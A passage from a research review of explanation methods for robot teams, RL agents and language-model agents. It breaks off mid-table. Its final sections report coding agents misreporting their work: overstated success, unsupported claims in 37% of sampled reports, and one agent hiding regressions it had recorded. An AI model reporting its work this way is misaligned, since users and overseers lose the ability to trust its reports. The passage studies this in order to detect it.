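The improved version uses a relevance filter, for which the designer specifies which predicates matter for each task and which robots must cooperate on it. For a question about the rescue, the program keeps only the predicates about the victim, and counts a state as a rescue only if the drone and a ground robot act together. The resulting answer is that the drone and one of the ground robots must both detect the victim.

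The filter also greatly reduces computation. In the worst case, the work of Boolean minimisation grows roughly as 3ⁿ, where n is the number of predicates across all the robots. Three robots with six predicates each give 3¹⁸, or about 387 million. Keeping only each robot's two predicates about the victim reduces this to 3⁶, or 729. In the experiments, the unfiltered program had not answered "when" questions about four rescue robots after an hour, while the filtered program took 0.03 seconds. The filtered program took about 4 seconds for 19 warehouse robots.

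In the same study, participants answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with filtered answers and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. If all the questions had the same format as the published samples, two-thirds were yes-or-no, and guessing would have averaged about 2.3. The unfiltered answers may therefore have been no help. They contained irrelevant conditions and lacked the information about cooperation, so the study doesn't show which of these defects lowered the scores.

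With this filter, explanations can include only the kinds of dependence the designer expected. If the drone has learned to delay every rescue until the fire is out, and the designer did not expect this, the program removes the predicate about the fire before looking for an explanation. Answers about what a robot usually does have a similar weakness, because the program counts only the actions marked as relevant. Suppose the drone detects the victim in 100 recorded states, waits in 60 of them and rescues the victim in 25. If the designer has not marked waiting as relevant, the answer could be that the drone is most likely to rescue the victim.

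### Robots that decide separately

The 2022 method treats the team as if one controller saw everything and chose all the actions. In many real teams, each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by the same three researchers, covers these teams. It assumes that the robots don't share a clock, so each robot's log shows the order of its own tasks but not whether they came before or after another robot's.

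Tasks that robots complete together connect the logs. Suppose three warehouse robots record the following:

- Robot 1: clears the aisle, then lifts the crate
- Robot 2: fetches the trolley, lifts the crate, then loads the van
- Robot 3: sweeps the floor, then loads the van

Robots 1 and 2 lifted the crate together, so the aisle was clear and the trolley was in place before the lift, even though no single robot recorded both. Robots 2 and 3 loaded the van together, so all the other tasks came before the loading. But the logs don't show whether robot 3 swept the floor before or after the other two lifted the crate.

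The program represents this as a Hasse diagram, in which arrows show which tasks must come before others. It goes through the logs one at a time, makes one node for each task and labels it with the robots that took part. It draws an arrow between consecutive tasks in each log, then deletes redundant arrows. If robot 3 had helped to clear the aisle instead of sweeping, the program would draw an arrow from clearing to loading and then delete it, because the path through the lift already shows that order.

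The finished diagram has four arrows between tasks:

- clear aisle → lift crate
- fetch trolley → lift crate
- lift crate → load van
- sweep floor → load van

This diagram allows eight orders of the five tasks. Clearing the aisle and fetching the trolley can happen in either order before the lift, and the sweeping can come at any of four points before the loading. The researchers proved that, for a single episode, such a diagram never contradicts a robot's log and includes each robot's full sequence of tasks.

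The program answers questions by combining diagrams from many episodes. It treats tasks that come before the queried task as conditions that are certain, and tasks with no fixed order relative to it as conditions that are uncertain. It then simplifies the conditions with Boolean minimisation and uses a template to turn them into a sentence with "must" and "may". If a user asks when robots 1 and 2 lift the crate, the program could answer that the aisle must be clear, the trolley must be there, and the floor may need sweeping.

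Both "may" and "must" can mislead here. The answer says the floor "may" need sweeping only because the logs don't show when robot 3 swept it, and the lift may not depend on the floor at all. "Must" describes what happened in the recordings, so if robot 1 clears the aisle first without needing to, the answer still presents that order as a requirement. A common clock would show the order of tasks in each episode but not whether one task depended on another. To find out, a designer could run the simulation without the sweeping and see whether the robots still lift the crate.

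### Eight nodes against 534

The researchers compared their diagrams with a baseline that draws a separate graph for each robot and places the graphs side by side. The table shows the largest team in each environment. In the last environment, robots open doors for one another by standing on pressure plates.

| Environment | Robots | Tasks | Nodes in a diagram | Nodes in the baseline | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions |
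|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 |

The difference in nodes is much less impressive than it looks, because a diagram describes one episode while the baseline includes every sequence of tasks from 100 episodes. A hundred rescue diagrams would contain about 800 nodes, more than the 534 in the baseline. In each environment, a diagram also has one node per task plus one for the start, however complicated the policy is.

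The researchers suggest showing users only the most frequent diagram, but in the rescue environment all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so none was the most frequent. The researchers still see regularity in these diagrams because they had only six different numbers of arrows. But two diagrams with eight arrows each can assign the tasks to different robots and put them in a different order.

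Much of this variety may not matter to the user. With nine robots and seven tasks, there are about 4.8 million ways to assign one robot to each task, so repeated diagrams would be rare even if the order of tasks never changed. If the robots are interchangeable, a designer could leave out their names and count how often each pair of tasks occurs in each order. Seven tasks form only 21 pairs, and a statement such as "the obstacle came before the fire in 97 of 100 episodes" would describe all the recordings.

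In the warehouse, every condition was labelled "may", and an answer listing 153 such conditions is useless to a supervisor. The researchers attribute this to the robots working at different times. The diagrams had 20 nodes and 19 arrows, as they would if four robots each worked through their own list and never shared a task. The logs then contain no order between one robot's tasks and another's. The baseline did worse in one respect, because it listed 267 conditions as certain. A better summary for such a team might say in one sentence that the robots work independently, then describe each one.

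Two small studies tested what people could do with the explanations. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. The participants saw tables of who does what, with written rules about the order, instead of the original diagrams. These tables covered the three most frequent plans and gave their likelihoods. If nine rescue robots never follow the same plan twice in a hundred episodes, the same display would show three arbitrary episodes.

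The baseline highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks, and these may not fit together. Suppose two robots divide the work in four equally common ways:

| Robot 1 fetches | Robot 2 fetches |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| A | C |
| B | A |
| C | A |

Each robot's most likely item is A, so a reader of the two graphs would expect both robots to fetch it, which never happens.

In the second study, 21 people answered questions about four robots and four tasks. They did significantly better with the new explanations on all three types of question, without taking longer. Some questions asked which tasks could happen next, but the baseline listed only the tasks that were certain to happen next. The study therefore shows that people can use information about uncertainty when they have it, but it did not compare two ways of presenting the same information.

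### Asking a simulator what would have happened otherwise

Neither charts nor diagrams can establish whether one agent acted because of another. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, address this with AXIS, a program in which a language model runs experiments in a simulator. It has four commands:

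- *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time
- *remove* reruns the episode without one of the vehicles
- *whatif* makes a vehicle do something else, such as stay in its lane
- *add* puts a new vehicle on the road

In one example, a car cuts in front of another and slows down to turn right. The second car moves to the left lane, and a user asks why. The language model receives the recorded positions, speeds and manoeuvres as text and chooses an experiment. When it makes the second car stay in its lane, the trip becomes slower and less safe. When it removes the first car, the second no longer changes lanes. The model also looks up a third vehicle, finds that it was giving way and concludes that it had no influence. The model revises its explanation after each experiment, and stops when it considers the evidence sufficient or after ten rounds.

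The method follows a psychological theory of how people select causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people are more likely to blame the alcohol than the tree. According to the theory, they imagine similar situations and choose the cause that goes along with crashes in most of them. The drunk driver would have crashed even without the tree, but a sober driver would not have. Without the simulator, one language model wrongly attributed the lane change to the first car moving ahead and making space.

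Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation agreed with one written by experts. It also used the explanations to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. The table shows the scores without and with AXIS.

| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
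| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, the evaluator predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions. The explanations from DeepSeek-R1 with AXIS therefore do not seem to have improved its predictions, although they received the second-highest rating for correctness. Gyevnár and colleagues think the longer explanations from reasoning models, which mention more causes, confused the evaluator.

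The improvements in correctness are probably overstated because, for each question, the researchers used the explanation from the round that the evaluator had scored best for correctness and preference combined. The models ran about five rounds on average, and the best of five attempts would usually beat a single attempt even if the simulator contributed nothing. However, explanations from intermediate rounds could also beat the baseline. The prediction scores played no part in the selection, so this problem affects them less, but they are imprecise. The percentages fit a total of 22 questions per model, so an increase from 59% to 73% would mean three more correct answers. The study had no human participants.

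AXIS did badly when another vehicle behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. The models treated every driver as obeying the traffic rules, so they never ran an experiment in which a driver broke the rules. When told that there might be hidden vehicles, the models either missed these vehicles or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may choose better experiments.

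Removing one vehicle at a time can also give the wrong answer, however capable the model is. If two slow cars are driving one behind the other, either may be enough to make a third car overtake. When the model removes only one of them, the third car still changes lanes because of the other, so the model could conclude that neither was the reason. It would have to remove both to find the cause. A car with four others around it allows 15 combinations of removals, but a robot among 18 others allows 262,143, and AXIS stops after ten rounds. The researchers tested it with no more than five vehicles and say it is unclear how it would work with many more.

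### How many robots one person can follow

A correct explanation of a team is of little use if its supervisor has no time to read it. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time the fan-out, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave an equation for it in 2004. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, describe the basic calculation:

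fan-out = time a robot can work unattended / time the operator needs to deal with it

If a robot can work unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can manage six such robots, a fan-out of six. Explanations affect both times. If reading one adds 5 seconds to every intervention, the fan-out falls to four, unless the explanation also lets the operator leave each robot alone for longer. To keep the fan-out at six, each robot would have to work unattended for 90 seconds.

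*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) assumes that each robot has its own task, and notes that interactions between robots could otherwise have a significant effect. For example, if two robots are carrying a crate and one gets stuck, both stop. The operator then has to understand two situations at once while the other robots wait. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) finds that even without this complication, older models of fan-out (the number of robots one operator can manage) were too optimistic, because they do not separate what a robot can do alone from how the operator divides attention.

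Experiments in which people control robots directly suggest a limit of around ten robots. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, had people search a simulated disaster area with 4, 8 or 12 robots, steering them and operating their cameras. Performance improved from 4 to 8 robots and fell from 8 to 12, while workload rose throughout. Few of the 35 studies that Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed looked for the number at which extra robots stop helping. Two that did proposed a limit of nine, and another found that performance levelled off at about six.

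The number of robots one person can supervise depends on what that person has to do. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that navigation was the bottleneck, and recommended automating it so that people could concentrate on finding and identifying targets. In a 2021 field exercise described in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), one commander directed about 100 drones and ground vehicles, some of them simulated, through a virtual-reality display. The commander started plans that the team had prepared in advance or gave orders such as "survey this building", and software could choose the vehicles. The display grouped vehicles by their current task.

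A program estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mostly from wearable sensors, and classed 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. But the exercise involved only two commanders, and both had helped to build the system. The program had also learned to estimate workload using data from a different task, and it took the visual part from a model instead of measuring it. The result shows that trained experts can direct a hundred robots as a few groups. None of these experiments tested whether the operators could predict what the team would do next.

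Directing robots as groups lets one person handle more of them but makes any single robot harder to observe and direct, a drawback Perkins measured in a series of experiments. A commander who sees that a group is surveying a building may not know that one drone has been covering for another all morning. Explanations of a group would therefore need to show the user when its members depend on one another.

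The same need arises when the agents produce answers instead of moving crates. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) warns that users may trust a result too much because several agents agree. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 20% when they rely on the same model and make the same mistakes. The user sees the same agreement either way. The paper proposes coordination explanations, which describe how the agents worked together, such as which agents supplied evidence to others and whether any could publish without human approval. Ideally, users would see this before the work starts, so that they could add an agent to check the facts.

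## Written summaries of policies by language models

A supervisor may prefer a page of plain English to a graph, a flowchart or a set of clips. Older programs produced English by filling in templates, so they could express only what a designer had foreseen. A language model can read a record of the agent's behaviour and describe it freely, including patterns that nobody defined as predicates, but it can also report patterns that are not in the record.

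### How SySLLM writes a summary

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, introduce SySLLM, a program that summarises a whole policy in prose. They tried it on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and on Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fends off monsters. SySLLM works as follows:

1. It runs the agent for a number of episodes, 50 in MiniGrid and five in Crafter.
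2. At every step, a captioner turns the agent's observation and action into text. For the warehouse robot, a caption might read "Aisle 4, battery low, charger two cells to the right. Action: turn right." The captioners in these experiments followed hand-written rules.
3. It stores the captions in order, with the episode number and the reward.
4. It adds a prompt that describes the task and asks for recurring behaviour, the way the agent makes decisions, performance figures and inconsistencies between episodes.
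5. A language model writes several candidate summaries. SySLLM converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, and ranks the candidates by their distance from the average. It keeps the one in the middle of the ranking.

The middle-ranked candidate is a compromise, because candidates close to the average tend to be general and distant ones tend to focus on particular details. If the record is too long for the language model, SySLLM splits it, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. The experiments used gpt-4-turbo, a model from 2023.

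### One summary compared with the agent's record

An earlier version of the paper, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), *From Actions to Words*, includes a complete summary. The agent had to fetch a key and open a door within 70 steps, and could see a window of 7 by 7 cells. Shortened, the summary makes these points:

- Navigation: the agent finds the key, adjusts its path to reach it, then heads for the door.
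- Efficiency: successful episodes take about 15 to 25 steps and often earn close to the maximum reward.
- Decisions: the agent has a pattern of "turning towards the nearest key or door once identified".
- Obstacles: there is no evidence of the agent getting stuck.
- Variability: its route varies somewhat, which might indicate exploration.
- Vision: it reacts to objects as they come into view, and must move closer to detect distant ones.

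The agent's results over 500 test episodes provide a partial check on the summary. The agent opened the door in 93% of episodes, with an average reward of 0.73 and an average length of 20 steps. If failed episodes last 70 steps and earn nothing, successful ones averaged about 16 steps and a reward of 0.78. The summary's step count is therefore about right, but "close to the maximum" somewhat overstates the reward.

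The summary's omission of failures is a bigger problem. At that success rate, the agent would run out of time in three or four of 50 episodes. The summary gives no success rates, although the prompt required them, and a reader would conclude that the agent never gets stuck.

The remark about vision is also doubtful. SySLLM made almost the same remark about a second agent, which could see only 3 by 3 cells. The researchers had trained the two agents to differ in how far they could see, so the remark misses the main difference between them. The prompt may have suggested the remark, since it asked for the agent's field of vision and mentioned that the agent might see only part of the grid.

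### Agreement with experts

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning judged the summaries. For each agent, three of them watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summaries, following instructions much like SySLLM's prompt. The researchers then broke all the summaries into individual claims and gave one point for a match and half a point for a partial match.

Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in SySLLM's summary. If an expert made five claims and the summary matched three fully and one partly, recall is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that the expert had also made, or accepted when the researchers presented them afterwards. Both averaged 0.84. Recall was lowest, at 0.69, for the door-opening agent with the wide view, and precision was lowest, at 0.77, for an agent that dodged moving obstacles.

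Admoni and colleagues conclude that the language model invented little. Their one example of a likely invention is the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls, which all three experts rejected. But at a precision of 0.84, about one claim in six lacked support, if none of the matches were partial. Some claims were also hard for the experts to reject, because nobody can verify an average over 50 episodes from two minutes of video.

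Precision was highest, at 0.93, for a Crafter agent that chose every action at random. One of the six main points in its summary was that its behaviour was predictable. Its results were predictable in that they were consistently poor, but its individual actions were as hard to predict as any policy's can be. The heading would therefore mislead a user who wanted to know what the agent would do next.

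### Preferring a summary and recognising an agent

The researchers also recruited 200 members of the public and analysed the answers of 192. They compared SySLLM's text with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, using the two door-opening agents and a third agent that acted at random.

In the first task, participants watched two minutes of complete episodes, read the text, watched the clips, and then decided whether the text or the clips gave a better understanding of the agent's overall behaviour. 75.5% chose the text, which also received higher ratings on all eight quality questions.

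In the second task, each participant saw only text or only clips and picked the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and the difference between them was not significant for any of the three agents. With about 96 people per group, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points in either direction, so it does not establish the paper's claim that the text was equally good or better. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than people who watched the clips, but not significantly more accurate.

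The two tasks call for different qualities in a summary. In the first, participants already knew what the agent had done, so they could value a summary for making sense of it. Several praised the text for explaining why the agent behaved as it did, and one mentioned the agent's odd turns. But the language model had only a record of observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was an inference that participants could not check.

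A summary could win the first task by being persuasive and do well in the second with one distinctive fact. Someone who read that an agent keeps picking up keys and dropping them again could spot the random agent even if the rest of the summary was wrong. Neither task required participants to predict what an agent would do in a new situation.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) cites research suggesting that people prefer text to graphics regardless of their expertise, and other research in which text led people to rely too heavily on AI. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, Admoni (2026) writes that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as summaries become more abstract and fluent.

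### Putting one branch of a decision tree into words

A designer can leave the language model less room for invention by giving it a short list of conditions instead of a long record. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, obtain the conditions from a decision tree that imitates the agent:

1. The program fits a tree to recorded states and actions. It then lets the tree act, notes what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, and refits the tree. This matters because the tree's mistakes lead it into situations that the agent rarely enters.
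2. To explain an action, the program follows the tree to that action and writes out each condition on the way, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
3. A language model receives the conditions, the action, a description of the task and three worked examples, and writes the explanation.

The result is a local explanation, although it often includes the strategy behind the action. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated disaster area of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. They wrote three policies by hand. One deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, another explores every room first, and the last follows a fixed route and ignores everything else. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly.

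| Agent's strategy | With a branch of the tree | With examples of its behaviour | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The first two rows cover only states where rescuing and exploring call for the same action, and each figure is based on 20 explanations. Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to describe the agent as trying to rescue people, which is what a sensible agent would do in a disaster. Giving it examples of the agent's actual behaviour did not correct this.

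The tree helped less with distant goals. When the exploring agent was one step from its destination, the explanations named the right room 70% of the time. When it was farther away, they named the right room only 25% of the time, although they named the right strategy 90% of the time.

In a study, 29 people, mostly students, predicted the agent's next action more accurately when given the tree-based explanations than when given explanations based on recorded examples, the bare list of conditions, or no explanation. Their odds of answering correctly were 4 to 18 times as high, though the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which comparison. They did not do significantly better with a human expert's explanations than with the tree-based ones.

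Participants did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on recorded examples, although they made much worse predictions with the latter. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation had not fitted the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of another agent. In the SySLLM study, by contrast, participants clearly preferred one format but did not identify agents significantly better with it.

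Zhang and colleagues found far fewer false statements in the tree-based explanations than in the alternatives. They also asked participants to mark any statements that seemed false, but the marks had no significant relation to which statements were false. Designers therefore cannot rely on readers to notice what a language model has made up.

The tree's accuracy also limits the quality of the explanations. The tree matched the agent's action 83% to 100% of the time in the disaster area, 78% in Pacman and 75% in another grid world. The program gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree, which avoids some errors but leaves more than a fifth of the decisions in Pacman unexplained. The tree may well fail first on unusual actions, which users are likely to ask about.

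### Predicting held-out behaviour from the summary

If readers cannot recognise a false summary, designers have to test it against the agent. They can generate the summary from some episodes and hold back the rest. A person or a second language model, given only the summary and a state from the held-back episodes, then predicts the agent's action.

A high score is not enough, because the reader may have predicted well without the summary. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, found this on familiar data about diabetes, credit and reoffending. Explanations by a language model that had no access to the system it was explaining scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5, apparently because the model knew which factors usually matter. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, measures how much an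 explanation improves a separate model's predictions. A simple version of such a measure is

gain = (accuracy with the summary − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose a user correctly predicts 70% of the warehouse robot's actions without a summary and 79% with one. The baseline is high because the robot spends most of its time driving down an empty aisle. The gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3. In low-battery states, however, the summary might lower accuracy from 40% to 35%, a gain of −0.05 / 0.60 ≈ −0.08. It would then mislead users where they most need it, so designers should calculate the gain separately for the situations that matter.

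Evaluators can also give the reader a summary of a different agent. If the reader predicts the original agent's behaviour just as well with the wrong summary, the correct summary contains only general knowledge about the task. SySLLM's remark about vision would probably fail this test.

### Testing claims in a larger environment

Kim, Mun and colleagues tested explanations in Crafter, a much richer environment than the grid worlds used in most studies. They trained one agent to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters, and wrote 41 scenarios in which a user asks about an agent's reasons, its plans, or what it would do if something changed. A language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the agent would do after a specific change to the situation. The researchers tested each prediction by making the change and running the agent.

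| How the language model wrote the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From general knowledge | 14% | 0.99 |
| With explanation tools | 17% | 0.99 |
| With tools, after reconsidering its draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| With tools, after testing its claims on the agent | 46% | 0.97 |

The tools included HIGHLIGHTS and a feature-attribution method. In Crafter, access to such tools barely improved the predictions. Other systems, such as *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also use language models to choose explanation tools that suit a user's question.

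Testing the claims helped far more. The program splits the draft into claims. For each doubtful claim, it changes the situation in a way that should change the agent's action if the claim is true. If one claim is that the agent is making a stone pickaxe to get iron, the program can remove the iron and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the program deletes or rewrites the claim. AXIS similarly revises its explanations of traffic by rerunning a simulation.

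The 46% is not the share of true statements, because a cautious explanation leads to easier predictions than an ambitious one. Each prediction concerns a single action, even when the user asked about a long-term plan. The study had no human participants, and the same language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the explanations and derived the predictions. Checking the claims increased the text the model processed per question from about 14,900 to 38,700 tokens (words or pieces of words).

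These were answers about particular situations, and a claim about a whole policy needs many more tests. Suppose a summary includes the claim that the warehouse robot recharges whenever its battery is low, and this is true in 95% of low-battery states. If a tester checks ten low-battery states at random, the chance of finding no exception is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The tester would need to check 59 states to have a 95% chance of finding one. SySLLM's evaluation in Crafter relied on experts' judgements, so neither study measured how well people or programs can predict behaviour from a summary of an entire Crafter policy.

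### Rare events, captions and long records

A summary can also be misleading because the recordings it is based on may not contain rare behaviour. If the robot does something dangerous in 1% of episodes, there is a 60% chance that 50 episodes will not include it. With five episodes, as in Crafter, there is a 59% chance of missing something that happens in 10% of episodes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) similarly criticises summaries based on abstract states or landmarks because they often come from limited sets of trajectories, with no formal way to evaluate how well they apply to new situations.

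Summarising in stages can omit rare behaviour even when it is in the record. Suppose a robot nearly hits a worker once in each of ten batches of episodes. Because each batch contains only one near miss, the language model may leave it out every time, and the final summary would then omit all ten. Designers can catch this by counting failures and near misses with an ordinary program and comparing the counts with the summary. They can also build a rare behaviour into a test agent, such as ignoring the charger in one aisle, and check whether the summary mentions it.

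Captions limit the information available to the language model, much as predicates limit a graph. In both cases, designers can find gaps by looking for identical descriptions that lead to different actions. Unlike a graph, a language model may produce an invented reason for behaviour that its captions cannot explain.

The model may also misread a complete caption. Zhang and colleagues had to specify which way was north, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treated it as the opposite of its direction on the map. They also had to explain that rubble does not block movement. Designers can describe the same episodes twice, for example once with compass directions and once with left and right, and look for claims that appear in only one of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the format of their prompts had little effect on how their explanations ranked against the alternatives, but this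 does not show whether information is missing.

Full captions also make records very long. In the disaster area, describing one state took about 1,200 tokens in words and 440 as a list of ones and zeros. At 1,200 tokens per state, 50 episodes of 20 steps would take 1.2 million tokens. The trained agent's Crafter episodes averaged 235 steps, and the researchers had to summarise them one at a time.

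A record can fit within the model's input limit and still be too long for it to read reliably. SySLLM's summary of the door-opening agent refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers recorded 50. The model may have taken the number from the prompt, which gave 70 as the maximum number of steps. Designers can test for such errors by asking the model questions with known answers, such as how many episodes there were or what the agent did at a certain step, and by shuffling the episodes to see whether the summary changes. They can also calculate the figures with an ordinary program and give them to the model, so it does not have to count.

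## Summarising the long runs of language-model agents

A warehouse manager might ask a language-model agent one evening why so many October orders shipped late. By morning, the agent has read the delivery logs, written and run a dozen scripts, drawn charts and left a one-page report. A run is one execution of a task, including all its messages, tool calls and files. The manager did not watch the run and must decide whether to act on the report.

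A language-model agent works in a loop. Software gives the model the task and a record of the run so far, and the model writes the next piece of text. That text may contain a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a web page or edit a file. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The agent still has a policy, in which the state is the record together with the files and websites the agent can reach, and the action is the text the model writes.

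Many methods for game-playing agents do not work for language-model agents. HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments by the gap between Q-values, but a language model produces probabilities for the next word instead of estimates of future reward. It also has no short list of actions to compare, because it could write almost anything. Rerunning the agent from an earlier step is difficult if it has since sent an email or a website has changed. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) add in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that existing explanation methods mostly cover isolated steps and cannot trace a result through a whole run.

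### One run and the policy behind it

A summary of a run describes one trajectory and should help the manager decide whether this morning's findings are sound. A policy summary would help with a different decision, such as whether to give the agent next month's logs.

A summary of an agent's policy and an account of a single run cannot replace each other. Suppose that in one run out of ten, the agent makes up a figure when it cannot find a log. "It usually reports missing data" is then a true summary of the policy, but the manager needs to know whether it did so last night. Even an accurate account of last night's run is weak evidence about the policy, because nine out of ten runs contain nothing made up.

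### What the closing report leaves out

The manager will probably start with the report that the agent wrote at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the work such reports cover. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents, with about 65 tool calls per session. They compared each agent's final message with the software's log of what the agent had done:

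omission = 1 − (actions that the report refers to / all actions)

The reports referred to about one action in eleven. In a session of 66 actions, that means six, for an omission of 0.91.

Much of what the reports left out may not matter, since few users want to know about every file the agent opened. Each claim could also match only one action, so "I ran the tests" counted as one action even if the agent had run them ten times.

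The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked which types of action it implied, such as reading, editing or running a command. They scored the answer by

F1 = 2 × actions in both lists / (actions in the model's list + actions in the log)

The score was about a fifth, roughly what a reader would get by correctly inferring 7 of 60 actions without inferring any that didn't happen (14/67, or 0.21).

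Neither result depended on whether the developer later had to correct the agent, so a user cannot treat a thin report as a sign that something went wrong.

The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log of its actions, though in general reports were not closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads it and edits it twice. A report that mentions reading, editing and testing would match all of the plan but only two-thirds of the log. This measure is approximate because a language model extracted the plans, and about a fifth of the extracted steps in a checked sample were not in the agent's text.

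An omission matters most when the missing information would change the user's decision, for example if the warehouse agent failed to find some of the logs and left that out of its summary. The manager could ask the agent to list everything it looked for and did not find, but this covers only the kinds of omission that someone has thought of.

Agents can even leave out problems they have already written down. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents built and improved other agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had recorded four tasks on which its delivered version did worse than before, but its final report mentioned none of them.

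### Claims that go further than the work

Closing reports can also contain false or unsupported statements. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in 435 reports, each sampled from a different SWE-chat session, against the session record. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more.

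To see what goes wrong, the researchers also classified 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13% | It reported 14 open tasks when there were ten |
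| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | It blamed one component for missing sound without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | It reported a new version as healthy, using a check of the old version |

Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. A user who confirmed that the tests passed would miss both problems, because neither set of tests covered what the agent had claimed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second agent should have described the test it ran and said that it had not checked startup in the real program.

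Correcting a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 messages and 5.6 minutes.

The 339 claims come from problems that users noticed, so problems that are harder to spot may follow a different pattern. The 37% avoids this bias because it comes from a separate random sample. But the developers all worked on public code and chose to share their sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that they joined between January and April 2026, so the figure may not hold for the newest models. That study covers 20,574 sessions from two collections. Yang and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reporting was a frequent problem and made up a growing share of problems over time.

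A second model can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the record, guided by the categories above. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

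A program that checks claims does not detect omissions and could even encourage them. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only supporting code. Deleting the whole statement would remove the false claim but also hide the real changes. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims.

### Reading the steps instead

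A user who doubts the report can look at what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well this works in three studies. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its plan, every action, interim summaries and screenshots, followed by a final answer.

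In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could change the plan or take over the browser, so the results reflect the person and the agent together.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
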